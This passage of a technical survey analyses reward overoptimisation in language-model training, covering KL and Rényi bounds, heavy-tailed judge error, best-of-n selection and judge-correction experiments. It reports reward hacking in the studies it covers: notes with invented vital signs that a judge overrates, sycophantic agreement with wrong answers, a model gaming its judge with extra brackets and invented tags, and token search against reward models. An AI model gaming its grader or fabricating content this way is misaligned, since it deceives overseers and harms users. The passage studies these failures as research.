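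The model has only one good response, which favours the envelope in this comparison. The envelope treats harmless and harmful rare responses alike until someone labels them. In simulations with four bad responses that the judge overrated by different amounts, the envelope removed more than 90% of the regret within 16 labels when there was one good response, but needed up to 64 when there were thirteen. A real model has far more than thirteen harmless rare responses. But real corrections generalise. One label on a fabricated fact can lead to a rule against fabrication, so a real judge may need far fewer labels than the theorem suggests.

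### Invented vital signs in clinical notes

The first experiment relied on that kind of generalisation. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations. The judge, Qwen3-8B, scored each note for completeness on nine elements, including vital signs. Because it gave credit for any documented vital signs, it overrated notes with invented readings. In one transcript, the doctor says only that the vital signs look normal, but the note lists a blood pressure of 120/80 and four other readings, and the judge gave it full marks.

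A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, supplied the true reward by rating quality from 0 to 1 and counting invented readings. A note with at least three invented readings counted as severe fabrication. No physicians took part. Another model rewrote the judge's rubric after seeing eight labelled notes, drawn either from π0 or from the envelope. The researchers then trained the note-writing model on pairs of notes ranked by the corrected judge. They ran each condition three times and evaluated 192 notes at each stage.

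| Training updates | Quality, labels from π0 | Quality, labels from the envelope | Severe fabrication, labels from π0 | Severe fabrication, labels from the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.651 | 0.651 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 32 | 0.663 | 0.659 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 64 | 0.589 | 0.666 | 15.1% | 2.1% |
| 128 | 0.563 | 0.658 | 19.8% | 1.0% |

After 32 updates the two conditions look the same, and a developer who checked then would have seen no problem with either. The failure appears between 32 and 64 updates, which is roughly what the late switch would lead us to expect, though the experiment did not test the formula for the switch. At 128 updates the difference in quality is 0.095, with a 95% interval from 0.049 to 0.150. The interval for the difference in fabrication is much wider, from 5 to 41 percentage points, because three runs are too few to estimate well how much results vary between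 runs.

Envelope labels mostly prevented harm in this experiment. Quality ended only 0.007 above the untrained model's, well within the uncertainty. The outcome was similar in an earlier version with older models and a single run, where severe fabrication rose from 0.8% to 17.4% with labels from π0 and fell to 0.2% with labels from the envelope.

### Agreeing with a wrong answer

The second experiment is closer to the theory. Qwen3.8-27B answered trivia questions after the user suggested a wrong answer. The researchers allowed only two responses, the correct answer and the user's, so they could compute each tilt exactly instead of training. The same model was the judge and was instructed to reward agreement with the user. The main test used 58 questions with verified answers.

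The original model gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. Optimising the uncorrected judge raised this to 6.4% at λ = 1, 12.6% at λ = 2, 37.7% at λ = 4 and 89.5% at λ = 8. With γ set to 0.74 to match the figure at λ = 4, the two-valued model predicts 6.2%, 12.2% and 92.0% at λ = 1, 2 and 8, close to the measured rates. The tilts are exact, so the agreement mainly shows that the judge overrated wrong answers by similar amounts across questions.

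At λ = 4, the error rate was still 33.5% after 256 labels from π0, because 97% of those labels went to correct answers. With 256 labels from the envelope, the error rate was 2.1%, below the original model's. Labelling both answers to every question took 450 draws from the envelope on average and more than 14,000 from π0. The ratio between these counts is close to 1/ε, as the theorem predicts.

### Labelling the judge-optimised policy instead

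A simpler remedy is to label responses from the policy trained on the uncorrected judge, without reweighting them. For the clinical notes, this worked at least as well as the envelope. After 64 updates, severe fabrication appeared in 1 of 192 notes, compared with 4 for the envelope and 29 for labels from π0. Of the 24 notes each method selected for labelling, 17 were the same, so the envelope's reweighting could hardly have made much difference. For the trivia questions, the envelope did slightly better, with an error rate of 2.1% after 256 labels, compared with 4.8% for the simpler method.

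The reweighting matters more when the judge overrates several rare responses by different amounts. In a simulation, the judge gave four bad responses scores of 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. The judge-optimised policy nearly always gave the first, so labelling its responses corrected only that score. Regret was about 4.0 without labels and stayed above 3.4 with these labels, whereas 64 envelope labels brought it below 0.2. Repeating the training and labelling might find the other flaws one by one, but each would need another training run.

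The envelope's guarantee assumes that V and R lie within the chosen distance of the judge, which Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge typically cannot be verified. In the simulations they set M and S using the true reward, which a developer would not have. For practical use they suggest basing M on the typical disagreement between judge and expert under the judge-optimised policy, and adjusting S until the sampler accepts a reasonable share of responses. Neither step measures the judge's largest error. If that error is on a response too rare to have appeared in any sample, the true reward may be outside the assumed class, and the bound would not apply to it.

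## Heavy-tailed error, and error that depends on the true reward

A heavy-tailed error makes E0[exp(μX)] infinite, so the Donsker–Varadhan bound is infinite at every KL budget. The error tilt does not exist either, because normalising it would mean dividing by infinity. The infinite bound is accurate, because policies extremely close to π0 can have arbitrarily large mean error.

### Large errors for almost no KL

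Kwa and colleagues prove this by construction. They choose a threshold t, raise the total probability of responses with errors above t to c/t, and keep the relative probabilities on each side of the threshold unchanged. The responses with errors above t therefore contribute more than c to the mean error.

Suppose the error exceeds t with probability t⁻³, for t ≥ 1, and let c = 10. Errors above t then average 1.5t, so the favoured responses contribute 15 whatever the threshold.

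| Threshold t | Probability above t under π0 | Probability above t under π | Exploited error | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 10% | 14.9 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 15.0 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.01% | 15.0 | 0.0024 |
| 10,000,000 | 10⁻²¹ | 0.0001% | 15.0 | 0.00003 |

With p for the new probability above t and q for the old one, the divergence is

KL(π‖π0) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

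The first term is at most (c/t) log(1/q) once t exceeds c. For a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks to zero as t grows. If the errors had the tail exp(−t) instead, log(1/q) would equal t, and the KL would settle near 10 nats.

Some policies near π0 have an infinite mean error. *What's in a ball?* (Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer, 2015) proves this for financial models with heavy-tailed losses. In this example, an error distribution with tail 1/t has an infinite mean, yet its KL from the one with tail t⁻³ is only 0.90 nats. A policy whose error follows the first distribution 1% of the time and the second otherwise has a KL of at most 0.009 nats, and its mean error is still infinite. So some policies reach the infinite limit, but none of them is an error tilt.

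### What happens to the true reward

The same small divergence that allows a huge error can barely change a light-tailed true reward. If V is standard normal under π0, a divergence of D nats can move its mean by at most √(2D), which is 0.55 at 0.15 nats and 0.07 at 0.0024 nats. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the true reward barely changes, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

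Their theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. When the score is heavy-tailed, the KL-regularised objective has no maximum for any β and the proxy tilt does not exist, so the outcome depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and KL would both keep growing, possibly along with the true reward, than that KL would shrink to zero.

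They are more pessimistic about a hard KL limit, where improving V and exploiting error draw on the same KL budget. In the example, at t = 1,000 and with 1% of responses above the threshold, making those responses more common raises the mean score at a rate of about 93 per nat. Improving a standard normal V raises it at a rate of 1/(the gain so far) per nat. After V has risen by only about 0.01, exploiting error therefore raises the score faster than improving V further.

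### Finite response sets and capped scores

A language model with a length limit has finitely many responses, so the error in the proxy reward has a maximum and an error tilt always exists. Kwa and colleagues therefore call an error effectively heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range.

The tilt then depends on very few responses. Suppose there are a billion equally likely responses and the i-th largest error is (10⁹/i)^(1/3), which reproduces the t⁻³ tail. The three largest errors are then 1,000, 794 and 693. At 0.15 nats, the error tilt has μ of about 0.016. It gives the response with the largest error a probability of about 1% and raises the mean error by about 10. That response accounts for roughly 96% of the increase, yet a sample of a million responses from π0 would have a 0.1% chance of including it.

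With a trillion responses and the same tail, the largest error would be 10,000, and a KL limit of 0.15 nats would allow an exploited error of about 70. The exploited error is bounded in both cases, but the bound depends on where the tail stops. Kruse and colleagues raise a similar objection to truncating heavy-tailed financial models, because the cut-off is always somewhat arbitrary.

A developer can also cap the score. Suppose that U always lies between 0 and 1 and that V has a heavy tail of very bad responses. The error U − V is then heavy-tailed, so the worst case is still infinite. But the proxy tilt exists and cannot multiply any response's probability by more than exp(λ), so its exploited error is finite and the attained share is zero. The cap is a drawback when very large gains or losses matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no reason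 to distinguish a large loss from an enormous one if its reward were clipped.

### Limiting a different divergence

Another remedy is to replace KL with a divergence that penalises large increases in probability more heavily. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is

D₂(π‖π0) = log Σ π(y)²/π0(y).

Exploited error is the covariance, under π0, of X with the ratio π/π0. A covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations, so

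exploited error ≤ (standard deviation of X) × √(exp(D₂) − 1).

This needs only a finite variance. For the t⁻³ tail, the standard deviation is 0.87, so a limit of 0.15 on D₂ caps the exploited error at 0.35. The construction of Kwa and colleagues far exceeds the D₂ limit. Between t = 1,000 and t = 100,000, its KL falls from 0.15 to 0.0024, while its D₂ rises from 11.5 to 16.1.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove finite bounds for every Rényi order above 1 when tails fall off like exp(−t^θ), even with θ below 1. They also derive the policy that maximises the score under a Rényi limit. At order 2, this policy drops every response that scores below a threshold and multiplies the probability of each remaining response by how far its score exceeds the threshold, so the weight grows linearly with the score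 instead of exponentially.

Kruse and colleagues find Rényi-type limits too strict for some uses in finance, because they can rule out plausible models with heavier tails than the analyst assumed. That objection is weaker in training, where the developer wants to rule out policies that favour extreme scores.

### Measurements of the tails

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens written by Llama 7B-chat. The small model's scores on random strings were roughly normal, as were Starling's on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random strings had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, and the researchers judged that result ambiguous.

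Random sampling reveals little about the extreme tail, so they also searched for high-scoring texts with a method developed for attacking chatbots, which replaces tokens step by step to raise the score. The best text scored 2.24, and Llama's probability of writing it is about exp(−1,340). A policy that produced this text 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and would raise the mean reward by less than 0.03. That is a very small gain for so much KL, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

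Both reward models date from 2023. Zhang and colleagues report that commonly used open reward models still often look light-tailed on the kinds of prompts they were built for, so one of their experiments adds heavy tails artificially. Another experiment attacks the reward model with chosen tokens and produces heavy-tailed scores from the model's own weaknesses. A light tail under ordinary sampling may therefore not persist once an optimiser searches for unusual texts.

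Some recent papers use "tail index" in another sense. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates a tail index for each prompt from scores between 0 and 1, and this index describes how the scores become rarer just below the maximum. Scores with an upper bound have no heavy upper tail in the sense used here.

Like the earlier checks for normality, these measurements are of the score, not its error. Kwa and colleagues take light-tailed scores as strong evidence of light-tailed error, but note that U can be light-tailed even if V and X are not. The capped score above is an example.

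### Independent light-tailed error

When the error is light-tailed, its relationship with the true reward decides what optimisation does to V. To find the distribution of V under the proxy tilt, average the tilt's weight over the errors that occur at each true reward:

E0[exp(λU) | V = v] = exp(λv + K(λ, v)), where K(λ, v) = log E0[exp(λX) | V = v].

If X is independent of V, the term K is the same for every v and cancels, so V is distributed as if training had used V itself, as in the earlier result. For any level M, training multiplies the odds that the true reward is above M + 1 rather than below M by at least exp(λ). If V has no upper bound under π0, its mean therefore grows without limit as β falls to zero. This is Kwa and colleagues' Theorem 4, which follows directly from the factorisation.

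The argument needs exponential averages that are finite at every λ, and the usual definition of a light tail does not guarantee this. Suppose V and X are independent exponential variables with means 1 and 2. The proxy tilt exists only for λ below 1/2. As λ approaches 1/2, the mean error goes to infinity, but the mean true reward, 1/(1 − λ), only approaches 2. Errors whose tails are lighter than every exponential, such as normal errors, do not cause this problem.

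### Errors that are larger at some true rewards

When the error depends on the true reward v, K can favour the values of v at which errors vary most. For a normal error with mean zero and variance s²(v), K equals λ²s²(v)/2. This grows with the square of λ, while the term that favours high true reward, λv, grows only linearly. Strong optimisation may therefore select more for noisy scores than for good responses.

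Kwa and colleagues give an example in a footnote. The true reward V is standard normal. The error X is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. X averages to zero at every value of V, so the two are uncorrelated. Calibration would instead require X to average to zero at every score. In this example, ρ is 0.86.

| λ | KL (nats) | Exploited error | Attained share | Mean V | Mean V if X were independent |
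|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.04 | 3.48 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.81 | 7.99 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 2 |
| 3 | 19.2 | 12.0 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 3 |

At λ = 1, 87% of responses have a true reward between −1 and 1, compared with 68% under π0. By λ = 2, nearly all do. Optimisation has then moved probability from the best responses, which the proxy scores exactly, to middling ones that it sometimes overrates by a lot.

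The footnote instead uses the threshold rule, which keeps responses that score at least t. As t grows, mean V under this rule tends to 1, not to 0 as the footnote states. A response outside the interval has no error, so it passes only if V is at least t, which for large t is far rarer than a large error inside the interval. Within the interval, a response with V = 1 needs a smaller error to pass than one with V = 0, so it is more likely to pass, by a factor that grows roughly as exp(t/4). The mean true reward of the responses that pass therefore approaches 1, but slowly. It is 0.36 at t = 5, 0.57 at t = 10 and 0.89 at t = 40.

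The proxy tilt has the same limit because the factor exp(λv) pushes responses towards the top of the interval. At λ = 10, mean V is 0.89. The correction does not affect the point of the example, which is that V stays bounded, whereas with an independent light-tailed error it would grow without bound.

Moving the noisy interval makes optimisation harmful, even though the error still averages zero at every true reward. If the error has variance 4 only when V lies between −2 and −1, mean V is 0.72 at λ = 1, −0.60 at λ = 2 and −1.21 at λ = 3.

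In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) used six reward models to score answers to mathematics and programming problems, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect answers often had a larger variance.

Suppose both groups have normal scores, with means that differ by Δ and variances s_c² for correct answers and s_w² for wrong ones. The proxy tilt then changes the log-odds of a correct answer by

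λΔ − λ²(s_w² − s_c²)/2.

With Δ = 1, standard deviations s_c = 1 and s_w = 1.5, and correct and wrong answers equally likely at the start, the share of correct answers rises to 60% at λ = 0.8, then falls to 50% by λ = 1.6 and 7% at λ = 3. Yano and colleagues derive the same condition for an eventual decline, s_w > s_c, when a developer picks the highest-scoring of many answers. The prediction for strong optimisation depends on scores staying normally distributed far into the upper tail. A larger variance alone does not establish this, since it could come from unusually low scores.

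Kwa and colleagues suspect that this general kind of dependence explains the fall in true reward that Gao and colleagues measured, because light-tailed, independent errors would not produce one. They allow that the reward models in that study may instead have had heavy-tailed errors, or that a better search might find heavy tails in open reward models too.

### Selection above a threshold

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the threshold rule in more detail. They keep a shrinking top fraction of options by score and follow two quantities among those kept: the correlation of score with true reward, and the mean true reward. They call Goodhart's law weak if the correlation falls to about zero and strong if it becomes negative. With independent errors, the results depend on the two tails:

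| True reward | Error | Correlation among those kept | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Exponential | Reaches zero | Levels off |
| Normal | Normal | Falls very slowly to zero | Keeps rising |
| Uniform | Power law | Becomes negative, then returns to zero | Rises, then falls back to its starting value |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Tends to 1 | Keeps rising |

In the first row, the distribution of true reward V among the options kept stops changing once the threshold passes the largest possible V. Beyond that point, an option's chance of passing is proportional to exp(V/m), where m is the mean error, so selection applies a fixed exponential tilt to the distribution of V. If m is 0.2, the mean true reward levels off at 0.81.

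The negative correlation in the third row arises because, under a power law, errors that pass a higher threshold tend to exceed it by more. Options with low true reward need larger errors to pass, so they tend to finish with higher scores. If error is independent of true reward, this kind of overoptimisation loses the earlier gains in mean true reward but does not push it below its level with no selection.

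El-Mhamdi and Hoang state that the correlation becomes negative when both tails are power laws and the error's tail is thicker. This holds only if the exponents of the two densities differ by more than 1, because the constant in their formula changes sign at that point. If the difference is smaller, the correlation stays positive as it falls to zero, and mean true reward keeps growing. This threshold agrees with a theorem of Kwa and colleagues, which requires about the same gap between the tails to show that mean true reward returns to its starting value.

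In their last theorem, El-Mhamdi and Hoang drop the assumption that the error is independent of the true reward. The true reward has no lower limit. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every true reward, but its tail is heavier where the true reward is lower. As the threshold rises, the mean true reward goes to minus infinity. A developer who checked the error's mean and variance at each level of true reward would not detect the problem.

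Majka and El-Mhamdi focus on error that depends on the true reward, and they base their definitions on the true reward. Under these definitions, Goodhart's law is strong if the mean true reward falls to its minimum, and weak if it stays below its maximum. The law is benign if the true reward reaches its maximum even though its correlation with the score disappears, as happens in their jointly normal case.

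In the second case, the true reward G is exponential with mean 1, and at a given G the error exceeds x with probability exp(−G(x^(b−1) − 1)), for x ≥ 1. Averaged over G, this probability is x^(1−b), a power law. The mean true reward among responses whose error exceeds x is also x^(1−b), because large errors occur mostly where G is close to zero. For x = 10, this mean is 0.01 when b = 3 and 0.0001 when b = 5. Selecting responses by score has nearly the same effect, because high scores come almost entirely from large errors.

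A thinner error tail therefore makes the true reward fall faster, the opposite of what the independent cases might suggest. This reversal depends on how the example is built. For b of 2 or more, the errors at any fixed positive G are light-tailed, and the power law appears only after pooling responses with true rewards arbitrarily close to zero.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also conclude that dependence does not change the outcome when true reward and error are both light-tailed. They prove this only when the two are jointly normal and the true reward varies more than the error. The footnote example is a counterexample to the broader claim, even if the error's variance inside the interval is 1.4 instead of 4. The error then varies less than the true reward overall, but mean V still cannot rise above 1 in the limit.

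## Best-of-n selection and trained policies

Real optimisers only approximate the proxy tilt, which can move them closer to the worst case or further from it. Best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses from π0, is simple enough to analyse exactly, but trained policies have to be studied through experiments.

### Selection by rank

Let q be a response's rank under π0, the fraction of reference responses that score lower. If scores never tie, best-of-n returns a given draw only when the other n − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability qⁿ⁻¹. Any of the n draws could be the one returned, so best-of-n multiplies a response's probability under π0 by n qⁿ⁻¹.

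This factor depends on the response only through its score. Like the proxy tilt, best-of-n can therefore exploit only m(U), the average error at each score. Unlike the tilt, it uses only the order of the scores, not the size of the differences between them.

The KL divergence is the mean logarithm of the factor under the selected response. The mean of log q is then −1/n, so

KL = log n + (n − 1)(−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

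The formula log n − (n − 1)/n for the KL divergence of best-of-n from π0 gives 1.40 nats at n = 10, 3.62 at n = 100 and 5.91 at n = 1,000. Earlier papers, including one by Gao and colleagues, treated the formula as exact. Mroueh shows that it is in general an upper bound, and that it is exact if no two responses have the same score and the scores under π0 have a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function.

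A language model has finitely many responses, so the second condition never holds exactly. The actual KL can be well below log n − (n − 1)/n when a few responses have much of the probability. Suppose π0 gives two responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the rarer one scores higher. Best-of-10 then has a KL of 0.89 nats instead of 1.40. Best-of-100 has 2.30 instead of 3.62, because it already returns the rarer response almost every time and a larger n can barely raise the KL.

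### Best-of-n and the tilt at the same KL

When reward and error are jointly normal, the average error rises linearly with the score. The exploited error of best-of-n is then ρσ_X times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, while the worst case is σ_X√(2D). At n = 10, the expected maximum is 1.54 and D is 1.40, so the attained share of the worst case is 1.54ρ/√(2 × 1.40), or 0.92ρ. The share is 0.93ρ at n = 100 and 0.94ρ at n = 1,000. Compared with the tilt, best-of-n exploits less error and gains less true reward by the same factor, so in this case it simply uses KL less efficiently.

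Other cases come out very differently. The table compares the two methods at equal KL.

| Case | n | KL (nats) | Attained share, proxy tilt | Attained share, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly normal | 10 | 1.40 | ρ | 0.92ρ |
| Wahi's five responses | 10 | 1.29 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| One-in-a-million flaw | 24 | 2.2 | 0.70 | 0.0001 |
| Near-tie at the top | 4 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.41 |

The third row shows the proxy that overrates one response in a million by 10. At 2.2 nats, the proxy tilt makes flawed responses about 140,000 times as common. Best-of-24 cannot make any response more than 24 times as common, so only 0.0024% of its responses are flawed. Best-of-n would need an n of about 693,000, or 12.4 nats, for half of its responses to be flawed, whereas the tilt reaches half at 7.1 nats.

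In the last row, scores of 0, 1 and 1.01 have probabilities of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05 under π0. The proxy is right about the first two groups, but responses in the third are worthless. The tilt treats scores of 1 and 1.01 almost alike, so it gives the worthless responses a probability of 9.8%. Best-of-4 picks a worthless response whenever one is among its four samples, which happens 18.5% of the time. Best-of-n is therefore safer than the tilt when rare errors get very high scores, but worse when overrated responses score only slightly higher than good ones.

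If the score takes only two values, all rules that favour the higher value and use the same KL give the same policy. Best-of-n therefore also reaches the worst case in Dandapanthula and colleagues' model of one good response and many bad ones.

The cap of n also gives limits on exploited error that do not need the log moment-generating function. Mroueh computes how far best-of-n can be from π0 under several other divergences. Using the chi-squared divergence, which is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), gives

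exploited error ≤ σ_X (n − 1)/√(2n − 1).

The bound on best-of-n selection requires only that the error have finite variance. For the heavy-tailed error with tail t⁻³, the worst-case exploited error is infinite at any positive KL, but best-of-10 can exploit at most 1.79. Selecting on the error itself would exploit 1.45.

### Mroueh's two results on the gap

Mroueh also bounds the KL of best-of-n from the proxy tilt directly. If scores lie between −M and M, the tilt uses D nats and n = exp(D), the bound is

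√(2π) λM (exp(2λM) − 1) exp(−D/2).

The last factor shrinks as n grows, but a larger D also requires a larger λ. A score in this range has a variance of at most M² under any policy, so D is at most (λM)²/2, and λM is at least √(2D). The bound is therefore at least about 20 nats at n = 2 and 120 at n = 10, although best-of-10 is only 1.4 nats from π0. D also cannot exceed 2λM, so the bound grows without limit as n increases.

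An identity in the proof is more useful. When best-of-n and the tilt have the same KL from π0,

KL(best-of-n‖π_λ) = λ × (mean score of the tilt − mean score of best-of-n).

For normal scores, this is 0.23 nats at n = 10 and 0.67 nats at n = 1,000. The difference between the two policies grows slowly with n because best-of-n narrows the spread of scores, while the tilt leaves it unchanged.

The other result concerns the limit of σ√(2D) on the gain in any reward whose tails under π0 are no heavier than normal. Mroueh asks when no policy can meet it, given how the reward is distributed after optimisation. If the variance factors are σ₀² before and σ_π² after, the gain is at most

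√(2 min(σ₀² KL(π‖π0), σ_π² KL(π0‖π))).

The second term can be smaller when optimisation narrows the distribution. Suppose scores are standard normal under π0, and the optimised policy gives normal scores with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. The usual limit on the gain is 2.15, the new limit is 2.10, and the actual gain is 2. Some of the KL comes from narrowing the distribution of scores rather than raising its mean.

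Mroueh links this result to Goodhart's law, but the result limits the gain in the reward being optimised and does not involve a proxy's error. It also does not explain why best-of-n falls short for normal scores. Best-of-10 narrows the spread of these scores, but its reverse divergence, n − 1 − log n, is 6.7 nats, which is too large for the second term to help. Mroueh's more general version, which uses Rényi divergences of order below 1, does not give a tighter limit in this case either.

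### When true reward must fall

Khalaf and colleagues study when increasing n must eventually lower the expected true reward. They conclude that if true reward increases with proxy reward rank at the bottom of the ranking and decreases with it at the top, the expected true reward rises with n and then falls.

The condition on true reward at the top ranks is sound. As n grows, best-of-n concentrates on ranks near 1, so if true reward is smooth and decreasing there, its expected value must fall once n is large enough. The rest of the classification, like the claim about tilts, fails if true reward changes direction more than once as the score increases. For example, if the average true reward at rank q is q − q¹⁰ + 0.5q¹⁰⁰, it increases at both ends but dips in between. The classification predicts steady improvement as n grows, but the expected true reward falls from 0.53 at n = 3 to 0.31 at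 n = 50, then rises to 0.46 at n = 1,000.

The condition at the bottom can also mislead when true reward changes direction only once. If true reward rises over the lowest tenth of ranks and falls at the same rate over the rest, best-of-2 is already worse than a single draw. Every rank is equally likely at n = 1, so the slope at the bottom has little influence.

#### Best-of-Poisson

The same paper introduces Best-of-Poisson, which draws one response plus a random, Poisson-distributed number of extra ones and keeps the highest-scoring response. The average number of draws can be any value above 1, so a developer can adjust the strength of selection continuously. When scores are uniformly distributed, the method's KL is at most 0.007 nats above that of the exponential tilt with the same mean score. Ordinary best-of-n is also close in this case, with a gap of about 0.02 nats at n = 2 and 0.005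 at n = 10.

Khalaf and colleagues argue that assuming uniform scores loses little generality, because one can replace scores with their ranks. But this replacement changes the tilt. Best-of-Poisson approximates a tilt in rank, whereas the target of KL-regularised training is a tilt in the score itself. With normal scores, best-of-10 needs a KL divergence of 1.40 nats to reach a mean score that a tilt in the score reaches with 1.18. Best-of-Poisson also limits how much more common any response can become, so it is a poor guide to how training would affect a rare, hugely overrated response.

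#### Experiments

In their first experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt and scored them with a reward model. They then introduced an error by setting the true reward equal to the score except among the highest-scoring responses, where it fell as the score rose. When this error affected the top 5% of responses, a softer selection rule with a well-chosen temperature gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from around n = 50.

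In the second experiment, the reward model AlpacaRM supplied the true reward. The proxies were much smaller models, with 44 million parameters, trained on between 10,000 and 80,000 of AlpacaRM's preferences, with either none or 25% of the labels corrupted. The researchers then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In runs where true reward peaked and then declined, their tuning method, HedgeTune, found the peak for best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson. HedgeTune needs true rewards for a sample of responses and assumes that expected true reward changes direction at most once.

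### Trained policies are not exactly tilts

A trained policy need not reweight responses by score alone, because gradient updates change the probabilities of many responses together, including some with the same score. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) shows in an experiment that this difference from score-only reweighting can affect true reward.

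The experiment used reference resets. Training starts with a KL penalty towards π0, but at regular intervals the current policy becomes the new reference. If each stage reached its optimum, the first would give π0 reweighted by exp(U/β). The second would multiply by exp(U/β) again, and after i stages the policy would be

π0(y) exp(iU(y)/β), renormalised.

This is the proxy tilt for a penalty of β/i. Resets should therefore do nothing that a weaker penalty could not.

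Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They plotted true reward against KL from the initial model for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, and no fixed β matched the runs with resets. At most one tilt by the proxy reward has a given KL, so the curves would have coincided if both methods had reached their optima. At least one method must therefore have produced a policy other than the proxy tilt.

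The gain was large for three of the four trained models. The table gives the share of summaries that the true reward model scored higher than a reference summary.

| Model | Fixed KL penalty | With reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Their explanation is that long training between resets moves the model to flatter regions, where small parameter changes barely change the score and proxies are more accurate. Late in each stage, the gradient became smaller and the proxy better predicted the true preferences on the policy's own outputs. The theory assumes continuous actions and a smooth true reward, so for language models it is a motivation more than a proof.

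They then replaced the KL penalty with a direct penalty on the size of the gradient. On school mathematics problems marked by a language model judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered 67.8% correctly with the gradient penalty, 55.5% with a KL penalty and 1.9% with neither. A 0.5-billion-parameter model trained with neither penalty learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and invented tags.

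The normal model gives a bound on such differences. If a trained policy is δ nats from the proxy tilt, it falls short of the optimum of the KL-regularised objective by βδ, but its mean error can differ from that of the tilt by up to σ_X√(2δ) in either direction. At a budget of 2 nats with δ = 0.1, the objective is only 0.05 standard deviations of the score below its maximum, yet the exploited error could be 0.45σ_X higher or lower, compared with a worst case of 2σ_X. A run can therefore be close to optimal on the objective and still have an attained share quite different from that of the tilt.

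### Data for measuring the attained share

Measuring the share requires many responses to the same prompt, each with a proxy score and a true reward. Aouad and colleagues collected suitable data for a different purpose, to study how much true reward a given number of human comparisons can support.

In their model, true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, a fraction p of all responses suit a given prompt, and M comparisons are available. The comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and nothing is known about the rest. Whatever the proxy and the policy, the expected gain in true reward is at most

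σ√(2 min(D, log(1 + 2pM))).

When pM = 1,000, this limit stops rising once KL reaches 7.6 nats. Any increase in the mean score beyond the limit must come from exploited error.

In the experiment, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 training prompts and paired them to get up to 300,000 comparisons. They then trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these comparisons. For evaluation, they used 128 other prompts with 8,192 responses each, and optimised each proxy on these pools by best-of-n and by exponential tilting. The best true reward grew roughly as √(log M) with both methods. For the smallest proxy, growth in proportion to log M fitted almost as well, with an R² of 0.990 compared with 0.992.

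### Calculating the share

The evaluation pools are large enough to estimate the share at moderate budgets. With N responses to each prompt, the calculation goes as follows.

1. Put the proxy and the true reward on a common scale, and subtract to get the error Xᵢ of each response.
2. Compute the correlation of Xᵢ with Uᵢ within each prompt. This estimates ρ.
3. Choose λ and give each response the weight wᵢ = exp(λUᵢ)/Σ exp(λUⱼ). The KL is Σ wᵢ log(Nwᵢ), and the exploited error is Σ wᵢXᵢ minus the plain average of Xᵢ. Average both over prompts.
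4. Do the same with weights proportional to exp(μXᵢ), using one μ for all prompts, and adjust μ until the average KL matches the one in step 3.
5. Divide the exploited error in step 3 by the one in step 4.

For best-of-n, the weight in step 3 is instead the chance that a response has the highest score in a random subset of n from the pool. For a trained policy, a researcher can sample from the policy, average the errors and subtract the reference average. They can estimate the KL from the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to the sampled responses. Step 4 still requires the reference pool.

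The scale chosen for the proxy in step 1 can change the answer considerably. If a proxy has a correlation of 0.8 with the true reward and the same standard deviation, ρ is 0.32. Shrinking the proxy to the scale that best predicts true reward makes ρ zero, and giving it twice the true reward's standard deviation makes ρ 0.89. The proxy ranks responses identically at all three scales, so the researcher has to report the chosen scale with the result.

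#### How many responses are enough

A pool of N responses cannot represent a KL above log N, which is 6.4 nats for 600 responses and 9.0 for 8,192. The estimates become unreliable well below that limit, because a strong tilt puts most of its weight on a few responses. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, 1/Σwᵢ², which is the number of equally weighted responses that would give about the same precision. For normal scores, it is roughly N exp(−2D) at a KL of D.

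| KL (nats) | Effective size, 600 responses | Effective size, 8,192 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1,109 |
| 2 | 11 | 150 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 20 |
| 4 | Below 1 | 2.7 |

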